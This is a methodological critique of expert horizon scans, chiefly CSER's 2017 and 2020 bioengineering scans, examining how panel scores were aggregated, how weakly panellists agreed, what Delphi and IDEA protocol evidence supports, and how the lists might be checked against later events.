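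A recent evaluation in Spain used a different measure of success. RedETS, a programme that scans for new health technologies other than drugs, identified 338 of them between 2016 and 2023. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, checked which of them later received a full assessment for use in the health system. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% had been assessed, and the programme had identified each of these three years before its assessment, which gave the health system three years' warning. But if the people who choose technologies for assessment also read the scan, being listed could itself make an assessment more likely.

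### How to run a fair test

A better test of the conservation scan would start with all the issues on the long list, including the rejected ones. The organisers would keep every summary and score, along with the share of the panel that had heard of each issue. Nobody can test a scan's choices later unless its records show how they were made, yet *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that there is no standard guidance on reporting how a scan identifies, selects and prioritises items.

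The next step is to write down what would count as success before looking at any outcomes. For the denitrifying bacteria, the criterion might have been that sediment in at least five other estuaries had become a net source of nitrogen by 2019. For synthetic meat, it might have been a 1% share of the meat sold in some country. These thresholds are arbitrary, and the panel might reasonably have preferred others, but setting them in advance is better than having someone choose more sensible ones when they already know which issues those will favour. If nobody had measured the nitrogen in other estuaries, the issue would count as "unknown" rather than as a miss.

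Precise criteria would also make timing easier to assess. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A panel may therefore be right about an issue but wrong about its timing by several years. Checking again after 15 or 20 years would avoid counting some late developments as failures, although a warning 20 years ahead is of limited use for planning next year's budget.

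The judges should have had no part in the scan, and they should not know which issues made the final list. The organisers could give them all 61 summaries in random order and the same format. Two judges would rate each issue separately, so that readers could see how often they disagreed. The blinding would be imperfect, because a conservationist may well remember that microplastics were on the first list. Asking the judges to guess which issues had been published would show how serious the problem was.

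They should also rate what happened in the world separately from how much attention it got. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, a check on a related list of research questions, similarly assessed relevance and effort as separate criteria. An issue with large effects and few papers would then count as a good warning that people did not heed, whereas it would probably have counted as a failure in a check based on publications alone.

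To measure coverage, another group would list the most important conservation developments of the decade without consulting the scans. The assessors would then count how many had appeared on the final list, how many had been submitted but rejected, and how many had never been submitted. If the panel had rejected important issues, the organisers should change the scoring or the discussion. If nobody had submitted them, the organisers would need different panellists or a wider search.

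None of this would show whether publishing an issue makes any difference to it. Researchers could test this by comparing issues that only just made the final list with issues that only just missed it. The two groups should be about equally promising, so if the published issues went on to receive much more research or attention from policy-makers, the scan would be a plausible cause. The lists for 2010 to 2016 are at least ten years old, and taking the three issues on either side of each year's cut-off would give 21 published and 21 unpublished issues. That is enough to reveal a large effect but probably not a small one. The comparison would work only if the organisers still have the old scores.

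## The first bioengineering scan and how its scores were combined

In 2016 CSER used the procedure that conservationists had developed to scan for emerging issues in biological engineering, or bioengineering, which applies ideas and techniques from engineering to living systems. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) describe the scan in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. They published enough about the scoring for readers to see how far the panellists agreed and to work out how much a different panel might have changed the result.

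The 27 participants all worked in the UK or the US. They had backgrounds in the natural sciences, engineering, social sciences and humanities, and between them they knew about research, industry, security and policy. Each submitted two to five issues after asking colleagues for ideas. After the organisers merged duplicates, the long list had 70 issues.

### From 70 issues to 20

As the conservationists had found, broad issues have an unfair advantage. "Regulation of bioengineering" takes in many narrower issues, so anyone who worries about one of them has a reason to give it a high mark. To keep the submissions comparable, the organisers sent participants an example written at five levels of breadth and asked them to aim for level 3. The example was about dual-use research, which people could use either to benefit humanity or to harm it:

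| Level | Example | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dual-use research in general | Too broad |
| 3 | Changing rules on gain-of-function experiments, which give organisms new or stronger properties, illustrated by a US moratorium | About right |
| 5 | A single symposium that discussed the moratorium | Too narrow |

The organisers then asked the participants to score every issue from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and potential impact on society over roughly the next 20 years. Before the organisers settled the shortlist, participants could save any issue that was about to drop out. They saved two, and one more was added later, so 31 of the 34 shortlisted issues seem to have qualified on their scores. This rule reduces the risk of losing a good issue, and a mistaken save takes up only a few minutes of the workshop.

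Each participant looked into three or four shortlisted issues before the workshop, usually outside their own specialism. After the discussion everyone scored the issues again in private, and the organisers presented the top 20 for a last look. The group decided that one of these was really an example of another and merged them, which let in the issue ranked 21st. It also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside bioengineering, with an issue slightly lower down. This was the final list:

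| When most relevant | Issues |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Artificial photosynthesis for biofuels; better photosynthesis in crops; new kinds of gene drive (genetic changes that spread unusually fast through a wild population); human genome editing; defence agencies' research in bioengineering |
| In 5 to 10 years | 3D-printed body parts; therapies using the body's microbes; vaccines and medicines made in plants; illegal drugs made with engineered organisms; altered genetic codes that isolate engineered microbes; automated design and testing; biology as an information science; information security in automated laboratories; effects of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources; corporate espionage and biocrime |
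| After more than 10 years | New makers of medicines; reusable technologies for responding to pandemics; the weaknesses of managing biological risk by lists of species; new models of ownership; securing the infrastructure of the bioeconomy |

The dates are less informative than they look, because the panel's suitability scores were not forecasts of when anything would happen. Wintle and colleagues added the three groups after the paper's reviewers asked for more about priorities and timing, and they call relevance "a subjective and fuzzy measure".

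### Putting the scores on one scale

The conservation organisers had converted scores to ranks because people use a scale differently. The bioengineering organisers used z-scores instead. A z-score restates a score as its distance from that panellist's own average, in units of that panellist's standard deviation, which measures how much their scores vary:

z = (score − panellist's mean) ÷ panellist's standard deviation

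Suppose two panellists score four issues. The first uses most of the scale, with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 300. The second gives all four similar scores, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 30.

| Issue | Panellist 1 | z | Panellist 2 | z | Average score | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1.67 | 690 | −0.33 | 795 | 0.67 |
| B | 300 | −0.33 | 750 | 1.67 | 525 | 0.67 |
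| C | 300 | −0.33 | 690 | −0.33 | 495 | −0.33 |
| D | 100 | −1.00 | 670 | −1.00 | 385 | −1.00 |

The first panellist's z-score for A is (900 − 400) ÷ 300 = 1.67, and the second's for B is (750 − 700) ÷ 30 = 1.67. A and B tie on average z-score, which seems fair because each panellist has one clear favourite. On average score, A wins by 270 points because the first panellist spreads her marks more widely.

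Z-scores also keep information that is lost in ranks. If the first panellist had given A only 320, it would still have been her top issue, but its z-score would have fallen from 1.67 to 0.72. A panellist who is especially alarmed about one issue can therefore raise its combined score by marking it far above the rest. In the most extreme case, a panellist would give one of the 70 issues a high mark and the other 69 the same low one, and the favoured issue would get a z-score of 8.3. That would add about 0.4 to its average across 20 or so panellists, which could be enough to lift an otherwise middling issue into the top dozen.

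The drawback is that z-scores correct for a narrow spread of marks even when it reflects a panellist's opinion rather than her scoring habits. If the second panellist really thought the four issues were almost equally good, the conversion makes her slight preference for B count as much as her colleague's preference for A. Z-scores also don't show whether a panellist thought the whole long list was excellent or poor.

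### How far the panellists agreed

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement across the whole panel with a statistic called Kendall's W, which is calculated from the sum of the ranks that each issue received. If everyone ranks the issues in the same order, these sums are as far apart as they can be, and W is 1. If the panellists' rankings are unrelated, high and low ranks tend to cancel out, the sums are close together, and W is close to 0.

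In the first round W was 0.150, which the paper describes as "substantial and statistically highly significant". The probability of getting so high a figure by chance was below one in a thousand trillion, but statistical significance shows only that there was some agreement, not that it was strong. The paper compares 210 pairs of panellists, which implies 21 scorers (21 × 20 ÷ 2 = 210). If 21 people ranked the issues at random, W would average about 0.05.

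Pairs of panellists agreed only weakly on how to rank the issues. The median rank correlation across the 210 pairs was 0.112, on a scale where 1 means two people put the issues in the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order reverses the other. Two typical panellists would agree about 54% of the time on which of two randomly chosen issues was more suitable, compared with 50% if they answered at random.

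Forty-eight of the 210 pairs (23%) had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about 10 expected by chance, so some panellists did share a point of view. But with 70 issues, a correlation of about 0.24 is enough to be significant, and the highest correlation for any pair was only 0.463. The paper's comment that those who agreed did so "quite strongly" is therefore hard to accept.

The lowest correlation in the paper, 0.002, is puzzling because if the true correlations were all around 0.1, about one pair in six should have been negative by chance. Wintle and colleagues may have reported the size of each correlation without its sign. If so, a few of the 48 pairs might have disagreed significantly.

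Part of the disagreement may come from the suitability score itself. Two panellists could agree on an issue's plausibility, novelty and impact and still give it very different marks, because one cares most about novelty and the other about impact. The published figures don't show how much of the disagreement arose this way.

A panel whose members barely agree can nevertheless produce a fairly stable average. Each person's ranking reflects partly a view that the panel shares and partly that person's own taste. A W of 0.150 with 21 scorers implies an average correlation of (21 × 0.150 − 1) ÷ 20, or about 0.108. On a simple model, then, the shared view accounts for 10.8% of the variation in one person's ranking and personal taste for the other 89.2%. Averaging leaves the shared view intact, but personal tastes largely cancel out:

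Variation due to taste after averaging = 89.2 ÷ 21 = 4.2  
Share due to the common view = 10.8 ÷ (10.8 + 4.2) = 72%

This means that if 21 similar people had scored the same issues, their average ranking would probably have had a correlation of about 0.72 with the original. The number of scorers makes a big difference:

| Scorers | Expected correlation between two such panels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
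| 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.86 |

With a correlation of 0.72, and if the averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the top 34 issues of two such panels would have about 25 in common, compared with 16 or 17 by chance and about 18 for two individual panellists. About nine places on the shortlist therefore depended on which 21 people happened to do the scoring. This estimate assumes that the second panel is drawn from the same kind of people. If British and American researchers share a blind spot, averaging their scores will preserve it.

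The averages were also too imprecise to separate issues with similar ranks. In their reply to the reviewers, Wintle and colleagues said that no issue had scored significantly better than the six ranked just below it, so the issue in 20th place was statistically indistinguishable from the one in 26th. However, each of the top 20 scored significantly better than each of the bottom 23. The highest-ranked issue after the first round, reusable technologies for responding to pandemics, scored significantly better than 61 others. The organisers published the final 20 without ranks because their scores were so close.

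All the agreement figures come from the first round of scoring, which decided the shortlist. The second round produced the final list, but there are no equivalent figures for it. The panellists may have agreed more after their discussion, but the paper gives no evidence either way.

### What the reviewers objected to

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. The reviewers praised the method and the choice of issues, though they thought people working in the field would find "not many surprises". They also asked which of the authors represented the likely users of the results, and made several criticisms of the design.

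One criticism was that the panel was too narrow in geography and outlook. The paper said little about how culture and values might affect the design and acceptance of the technology, and it discussed regulation mostly in Europe and the US, although other countries were already important in the field. In response, Wintle and colleagues put "transatlantic" in the title, stated the limitation near the start, and recommended that future scans include people from other parts of the world, especially China, where much research is unpublished or hard to find from abroad. These changes made the limitation clear, but they could not add the issues that a Chinese or Brazilian panellist might have submitted. The next scan had 38 participants from 13 countries, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*.

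However, the make-up of a panel does not determine its list in any simple way. More of the participants worked on food, agriculture and the environment than on health, yet the final list leaned towards health. Wintle and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the importance society places on health and the much larger investment in it. If so, the panellists were guided partly by existing funding, which seems ill-suited to finding neglected issues.

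To find out which issues mattered most, the reviewers also asked the authors to imagine having five minutes to advise the head of a research funder on how to spend an extra $50 million on synthetic biology over ten years. The authors replied that priorities depend on how far ahead a policy-maker is looking, and pointed to the three time groups. That is only a partial answer, because a funder who cares about the next five to ten years still has ten issues to choose from. But a ranking would have implied more precision than the scores could support. It would probably also have favoured broad issues, which the authors said still tended to rank higher in their experience, despite the guidance on breadth.

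The reviewers also asked for a table of all 70 original issues with some indication of their rank. Wintle and colleagues doubted it would be useful because they had changed titles and reworked some of the issues, but they offered to consider it for the supplementary material if the journal thought it essential. This was a missed opportunity, because anyone who wants to check whether the panel chose well needs to know what it rejected.

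The rewriting also makes a later check harder. The reviewers found the summaries uneven and criticised six in particular. "Human genome augmentation" became "human genome editing", and "low-profile biocrime" became the narrower "corporate espionage and biocrime". The new versions are clearer, but they differ slightly from what the panellists scored. If one turns out to be right or wrong, that will be partly because of the revision.

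### Sackman's critique of Delphi

The reviewers called the Delphi technique "a very blunt foresight instrument" and cited a 1975 book by Harold Sackman, a critic within RAND, where the technique began. Sackman (1974) had made his case in a RAND report, *Delphi Assessment*, after examining about 150 Delphi studies. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments showed that it worked. The reviewers asked only that people use it cautiously and alongside other methods such as trend analysis.

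Sackman complained that experts gave snap answers. When he took part in a Delphi study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the study's director that he had no confidence in the results. He also thought that many questions were too vague to have a right answer. One question asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. An expert thinking of printed books might answer the sixteenth century, while one thinking of interactive computer services might answer the 1980s. Sackman compared such questions to inkblots, on which people project their own hopes and stereotypes.

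He also argued that feedback could produce agreement without improving accuracy. His evidence included a 1930s experiment by McGregor, who asked people to estimate the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. When they had no information, the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1 million. McGregor later gave the same people past figures that were five times too high, and 76% of them answered between 150,000 and 200,000. The true figure for the previous year was about 35,000.

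Wintle and colleagues accepted that Delphi has a mixed record. They said trend analysis would probably predict better than Delphi for precisely defined events with good past data, but they were trying to organise judgements about complex futures for which no such data existed. They also cited evidence that Delphi improves on ordinary meetings, and said they believed its benefits would carry over to foresight more broadly.

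That evidence comes from Rowe and Wright (2001), who reviewed experiments on Delphi in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Leaving aside ties and mixed results, Delphi groups were more accurate than traditional groups in five studies and less accurate in one. They were also more accurate than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Much of this evidence postdates Sackman's critique. However, many of the experiments used students, simplified versions of Delphi, and factual questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. The findings therefore give only indirect support to a horizon scan, whose suitability scores cannot be right or wrong.

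In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that accuracy improved more when panellists saw one another's reasons than when they saw only averages or got no feedback. The bioengineering workshop gave participants plenty of one another's reasons. But a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow found that panels became more accurate from round to round on questions in their own field, and less accurate on questions outside it. In a panel that ranges from plant science to arms control, most people are scoring any given issue from outside their field.

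The scan's design only partly answers Sackman's objections. Participants had time to research and discuss the shortlisted issues before the second scoring, so those scores were hardly snap judgements. The first scoring is more open to that criticism, because participants judged 70 summaries on subjects many of them did not know, and it eliminated about half the list. The guidance on breadth reduced vagueness, though an issue such as "shifting ownership models in biotechnology" could still mean many things.

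Researchers did not abandon the Delphi technique as Sackman had recommended. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) report in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that several disciplines now use it, and that medicine in particular treats it as a gold standard for eliciting expert opinion. Its popularity doesn't refute Sackman's criticisms, which included a complaint about how popular it already was.

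CSER's briefing for policy-makers, *Emerging opportunities and risks associated with biological engineering*, was less careful than the paper. It described the scan as using a "more objective" technique than the usual unstructured ways of consulting experts. The comparison is defensible, because anonymous scoring limits the influence of the most outspoken panellists. But the paper itself calls setting priorities "an inherently subjective process", and the briefing left out how little the panellists had agreed. It also described only 11 of the 20 issues, without explaining the choice.

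### Issues too familiar or too improbable

Wintle and colleagues stress that the final 20 are not necessarily the issues they considered most important. Some were left out because they were a poor fit with the aims of the scan, for one of three reasons:

- People in bioengineering already knew about them or discussed them widely. The example in the paper is the extreme risk posed by a small group with malicious intent and growing access to resources.
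- They were too broad, such as adaptive governance as an issue in its own right.
- They were too improbable, too difficult scientifically or too far off. Xenobiology, the attempt to build living things with a biochemistry unlike nature's, fell into this group.

The rule against familiar issues is normal for a horizon scan. The rule against improbable ones is harder to defend, and the authors concede that the reasons they excluded such issues can also make them good subjects for a scan. Judgements about what is improbable can also be unreliable. One of their examples of an improbable issue is engineering nerve cells to connect better with computers, yet brain–machine interfaces, which may be the same issue or a closely related one, had scored well enough to reach the top 20.

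The two rules together are awkward for a centre concerned with extreme risks. The panel could leave out a route to catastrophe because it was already well known or because it seemed far-fetched, and few extreme risks are likely to be both unfamiliar and fairly plausible.

Low probability is a poor reason to ignore a danger if the harm would be great enough. Suppose one development has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 500 for the first and 100,000 for the second. A panel that marks down improbable issues may well list the first and drop the second. But nobody can estimate a 0.1% chance for an untried technology with much confidence, and a panel that admitted every conceivable catastrophe would fill its list with far-fetched ones. A panel therefore needs some threshold of plausibility, but for this purpose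 the threshold should be lower when the possible harm is greater.

Mirror cells, which would count as xenobiology on a broad definition, illustrate the problem. A panel in 2016 could reasonably have thought them too remote for a list of 20 issues, but within ten years the conservation panel had listed the risk from them. A written record of the idea from 2016 would have been useful.

Wintle and colleagues suggest a separate exercise for improbable issues. Asking panellists to score plausibility, novelty and impact separately would take less work. The organisers could then publish their 20 issues as before and add a short list of issues that scored low on plausibility but very high on impact.

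## The second bioengineering scan and the effect of discussion

CSER ran a second bioengineering scan in 2019 and published it in 2020. The first panel had come entirely from the UK and the US, so the organisers recruited 38 people from six continents. Half of them were new to the exercise, and the newcomers included a higher proportion of social scientists. The panel's members acknowledge in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* that it still had too few people from industry, government and local communities. Most members came from developed economies.

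The organisers also widened the definition of bioengineering to include, for example, mechanical implants. The first panel had voted to drop brain–machine interfaces because they seemed outside the field. Three years later, a closely related issue, electronic probes that mimic nerve cells, made the final list.

Each participant submitted two to five issues, which came to 83 after the organisers had merged duplicates. The participants then had about three weeks to score every issue for suitability, without giving any two the same score, and to say whether they had heard of it before. The organisers averaged the z-scores, as in the first scan, and kept the top 41. On 9 October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge. They discussed each issue for about ten minutes, which must have taken nearly seven hours in all, and scored it again anonymously. The 20 issues with the best scores made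 up the final list:

| When most relevant | Issues |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Access to biotechnology through outsourcing; crops for changing climates; designing proteins by function; philanthropic influence on research agendas; regulation of DNA databases |
| In 5 to 10 years | Gene drives in agriculture; neuronal probes; distributed drug manufacturing; engineered viruses that kill bacteria; human genomics combined with new computing technologies; engineered microbes in agriculture; plants that clean contaminated soil; edible vaccines grown in plants; personalised medicine |
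| After more than 10 years | Materials made from biological sources; plants that release chemical signals; malicious use of advanced neurochemistry; better carbon capture; replacement organs from pigs; governance of cognitive enhancement |

The organisers thought this list differed substantially from the first, though gene drives, vaccines grown in plants, replacement organs and distributed drug manufacturing appear in some form on both. They suggested that the differences came from the wider definition, the new participants and three years of new research. All three changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The preference for novelty may also have contributed, because the 19 returning participants had already heard of everything on the first list.

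Yet the second list was not very novel by the panel's own account. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of any given issue in the final 20. The conservation panel for 2026 normally dropped any issue that more than 55% of its members knew. Under that rule, at least half of the bioengineering list could have been dropped, since the median issue was known to 68%. These issues may still be new to a minister, but in that case the panel is passing on what its field already knows.

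### Cynics and proposers

About four weeks before the workshop, the organisers sent out the shortlist and assigned each issue at least two "cynics", whose main job was to research the background and give the others a fairly neutral introduction. The person who had proposed the issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken, one more than the 2010 conservation workshop required.

Without this rule, someone who had proposed edible vaccines might begin by saying that children could avoid needles, and not mention how hard it is to get a vaccine through the gut intact.

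The journal's reviewers thought the rule dealt with the main weakness of such meetings, the influence of the loudest participant, but it restrains only the proposer. A forceful cynic could dominate the discussion just as easily, though the second cynic would know enough to object.

The organisers reckoned that every issue would have at least three well-informed people, its proposer and two cynics. But 13 of the 38 participants did not attend the workshop. If those 13 had proposed a proportional share of the 41 shortlisted issues, about 14 issues had no proposer in the room (41 × 13 ÷ 38 ≈ 14). For a highly technical issue, the absent proposer may have been the panel's only specialist.

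### The IDEA protocol

The organisers based the scan on the IDEA protocol, a method designed for estimating probabilities and quantities. Experts first investigate a question on their own and give a private estimate. A facilitator then shows them one another's answers, and they discuss why the answers differ. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, often by taking the average. The experts talk to one another directly, unlike in a traditional Delphi study. They are not asked to reach a consensus.

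Hanea and Hemming's *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* sets out three questions for a probability. Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest plausible value, then their best estimate. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and staying too close to it. For a quantity, experts answer a fourth question about how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes.

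Suppose an expert estimates how many gene-edited crops will be on sale in 2030. She answers 20, 60 and 30, and is 50% confident in her range. A colleague may have given a range in which he is 80% confident, so the facilitator stretches both to 90% before comparing them. Hers becomes:

Lowest = 30 − (30 − 20) × 90 ÷ 50 = 12  
Highest = 30 + (60 − 30) × 90 ÷ 50 = 84

The main evidence for the protocol comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Five university teams forecast political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that, in the IDEA team's part of the tournament, 150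 people answered at least one of 155 questions over four years, typically in groups of about ten. They ranged from self-taught amateurs to intelligence analysts, and nobody answered more than 96 questions.

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compared the IDEA protocol with a simple average of people's forecasts and with a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. The researchers found that IDEA performed well relative to both. They warned that some results were not statistically significant and that the study may have been too small to detect some important effects, and they treated their findings as conjectures to investigate further.

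This evidence makes it plausible that IDEA can compete with a prediction market, but does not establish that IDEA is better. The organisers of the bioengineering scan cite the same trial for both claims. They write in their methods section that IDEA has "performed well relative to prediction markets", but elsewhere they say that structured approaches such as IDEA "outperform" them.

The stronger claim has since spread. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, used the same procedure, including the cynics, to choose 12 issues about AI and enhancing soldiers. They say that IDEA has outperformed other forecasting methods on unstructured problems. But the tournament questions had precise wording and deadlines, so they were about as structured as questions about the future can be.

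### Did discussion make the forecasts better?

Most participants in the tournament had better average Brier scores after discussing the questions than before. Hanea and colleagues point out that they had no control group that made a second estimate without discussion, so thinking again may have produced some of the improvement. They also found that participants who posted more comments and shared more material tended to forecast more accurately. This could be because discussion helps, or because the keenest participants were better forecasters to begin with.

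People also gave narrower ranges after the discussion, which showed that they had become more confident. But the more confident forecasters showed little sign of being more accurate, so a panel that feels surer of its list after a workshop should not treat that as evidence that the list has improved.

### From probabilities to suitability scores

No event can prove a suitability score right or wrong, so the organisers of a scan cannot learn whose scores deserve more weight, however many scans the panellists have joined. In the forecasting tournament, Hanea and colleagues grouped each year's best forecasters together the following year. These groups beat the others every year, although the difference was not statistically significant. Hanea and Hemming say that even with forecasts, measuring how well one person's probabilities match events requires hundreds of similar questions.

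Some of the benefits of discussion probably do carry over. The panel listed plants that release chemical signals to repel pests, such as wheat engineered to give off an aphid's alarm signal. The wheat worked in the laboratory but did not reduce the number of aphids in the field. A panellist who learned this from a cynic should have changed their view of how plausible the technology was, just as a forecaster would. Discussion could also reveal that two people had understood an issue differently. But knowing more about the wheat would not tell a panellist how to weigh plausibility against novelty and impact.

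The tournament evidence therefore supports the discussion more strongly than it supports the resulting ranking. The organisers could test part of the ranking by asking panellists for a forecast alongside each score. For gene drives in agriculture, panellists might estimate the probability that a regulator will approve a field trial against a farm pest by a given date. Once those dates had passed, comparing the forecasts from before and after the workshop would show whether discussion had improved the panel's judgement of what was plausible.

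### Why the ranking changed so much

Discussion seems to have greatly changed the scan's results. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. The organisers took this as a sign that deliberation had changed people's views and scores.

A random reshuffle of the shortlist would have produced about the same result. If the second scores had been unrelated to the first, about 10 of the first-round top 20 would have stayed in the top 20 (20 × 20 ÷ 41 = 9.8), compared with the nine that did. There would also have been about a one-in-five chance that four or more of the top five came from outside the original top 20.

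A change in scorers could in principle explain this, because all 38 participants could score in the first round but only 25 attended the workshop. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain it, since people rarely give identical marks a month apart. The table gives rough estimates of how many of the original top 20 would have stayed in the top 20 in each case. The first two estimates assume that the panellists agreed with one another about as weakly as those in the first scan did, and that the absentees had typical views.

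| Second round of scoring | Issues remaining in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| The 25 attendees repeat their earlier marks exactly | About 17 |
| 25 new but similar people score without any discussion | About 14 |
| The new scores are unrelated to the old ones | About 10 |
| What happened | 9 |

On these figures, the absences explain about three of the eleven changes. The second row allows generously for inconsistency, because it replaces each person's tastes with someone else's, and about 14 issues still remain. The workshop itself therefore probably caused several of the changes. The organisers published the anonymised score sheets, which could be used to calculate the actual level of agreement instead of borrowing one.

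It is harder to tell whether the participants had learned something or had merely influenced one another. Private scoring makes it easier for a panellist to disagree with a senior colleague, but a fluent speaker who is wrong can still persuade her. The format may also have affected the scores. In the first round, participants could compare all 83 summaries before settling on their marks. At the workshop, they scored each issue after discussing it, and may have applied a different standard in the morning than late in the afternoon.

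The discussion did little to remove familiar issues. On average, 71% of the panel had heard of an issue on the shortlist, compared with 69% for an issue on the final list. If people learned something that changed their scores, it was probably about plausibility or impact.

A future scan could separate learning from influence by dividing the workshop into two groups that discuss the same issues in different rooms. If both groups promoted the same issues, the reason would probably be the evidence they had both seen. If they promoted different ones, much would depend on who was in the room. Two groups of 12 would give noisier averages than one of 25, so the organisers would need to repeat the test in several scans.

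Some of the 42 issues that never reached the workshop would probably have done well if participants had discussed them. Among the shortlisted issues, a high first-round score gave no advantage in reaching the final list. Scores that couldn't be used to tell the 5th issue from the 35th are unlikely to have been reliable for telling the 41st from the 42nd. The organisers could test this by adding five rejected issues, chosen at random, to the next workshop, which would take another 50 minutes.

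### Did the devil's advocates help?

The organisers added to the method by giving four participants secret instructions. Two were to propose more speculative and transformative issues than they otherwise might, and the other two were to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The organisers wanted the panel to consider improbable events with a large impact, which most forecasting methods handle badly. This was a sensible thing to try, because the first scan had excluded some issues for being too improbable.

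The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six made the shortlist and four the final list. The organisers called this disproportionately successful, because 20 places shared among 38 participants is only about one for every two people. But these two had proposed more than four issues each, while everyone else had averaged about two. It is fairer to compare their issues with the success rate for all issues:

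| Stage | Devil's advocates | All issues | Chance of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list to shortlist | 6 of 9 (67%) | 41 of 83 (49%) | 23% |
| Shortlist to final list | 4 of 6 (67%) | 20 of 41 (49%) | 31% |
| Long list to final list | 4 of 9 (44%) | 20 of 83 (24%) | 14% |

Their issues did better than average at both stages, but this could easily have been luck. If all issues had been equally likely to succeed, an average of about two out of nine randomly chosen issues would have made the final list, and four or more would have made it about one time in seven. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because all nine issues came from two people, who may have been good at thinking of issues.

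There is also little evidence that their proposals were unusual. On average, 68% of the panel had heard of each one, compared with 70% for issues in general. The organisers point out that the figure drops to 61% without the two best-known proposals. But leaving out the most familiar issues would lower anyone's average, and the organisers did not do the same for the other participants' proposals.

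Scoring well is an odd test of someone whose job is to suggest improbable things, because the suitability score rewards plausibility. The four successes may mean that the advocates persuaded the panel to take unlikely dangers seriously, or that their proposals were not very unlikely. The organisers do not identify the four issues in the article, so readers cannot judge for themselves. They also give no separate results for the pair who argued against the majority at the workshop.

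Most of these figures are available because the journal's reviewers asked for them. The reviewers requested the success rate of the devil's advocates, the changes in ranking, the share of the panel that knew each issue, and the long list with its scores. The first scan's organisers had been reluctant to publish theirs, but the second scan's organisers put the scores online.

### One score or three

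Before the scan, the organisers considered asking for a range around each score to show the panellist's uncertainty. They decided against it because experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty, and they feared that asking would encourage overconfidence. This reason is surprising because the organisers were using the IDEA protocol, whose developers ask for ranges partly to reduce overconfidence. However, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, say that more research is needed to confirm that asking for ranges improves people's best estimates of one-off events.

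A better reason to leave out the ranges was that they would not have shown what a panellist was unsure about. A panellist who gave an issue a suitability of 300 to 700 might be unsure whether the technology would work, how much harm it would do or how much novelty should count.

The organisers also considered separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, but decided against them because they would burden the participants for little benefit and make the results harder to compare with the first scan. The concern about burden is reasonable, since each person would have had to give 249 marks in the first round instead of 83. The concern about comparability is less convincing, because the panel and the definition of the field had already changed, and the participants could have kept the overall score as well.

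A smaller change would have been to ask each participant to score the plausibility of each of the 41 shortlisted issues before and after discussing it. That would have added 82 marks per person and shown how much the new ranking resulted from people changing their minds about what was likely to happen.

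## How the bioengineering lists compare with events to 2026

The reviewers of *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the paper on the second scan, asked whether any of the issues published in 2017 had come into effect. The organisers replied in the paper that a full answer would need a method and an article of its own. They do not appear to have written that article. They also planned to repeat the scan every three years, but a third list, due in about 2023, does not seem to have been published.

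Instead they added a paragraph on four of the 2017 issues: human genome editing, defence research, better photosynthesis and technologies for responding to pandemics. They chose these four because each seemed to have become more prominent, so readers cannot use the paragraph to work out a hit rate. It also wrongly dates the announcement of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls, to late 2019. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced their birth in November 2018. A court sentenced him to prison in December 2019, which may explain the confusion. The error makes the 2017 list appear to precede the announcement by two years instead of one.

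The 2024 reprint of *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* gives the right year for the twins. But it still describes the COVID-19 vaccines as candidates under evaluation, although people had received billions of doses by then.

### Ten issues due within five years

The 2017 and 2020 lists each have five issues in their nearest-term group, which covers the following five years. Those periods ended in 2022 and 2025, so all ten issues can now be checked.

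Wintle and colleagues define relevance as how directly, and therefore how soon, an issue could measurably interact with risks to society. An issue could qualify because it was already under way or near a tipping point, so the panels were not claiming that these ten things would arrive within five years. The 2020 paper is worded less carefully. Its text also refers to relevance, but its table caption describes the groups as a "likely timeline for realisation", which sounds much more like a forecast.

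The wording of the issues makes them even harder to check. In its briefing on the 2017 list, CSER told policy-makers that artificial photosynthesis might contribute to carbon capture if technical hurdles could be overcome. No event could prove this wrong, so an assessor has to choose a criterion that the panel never agreed to.

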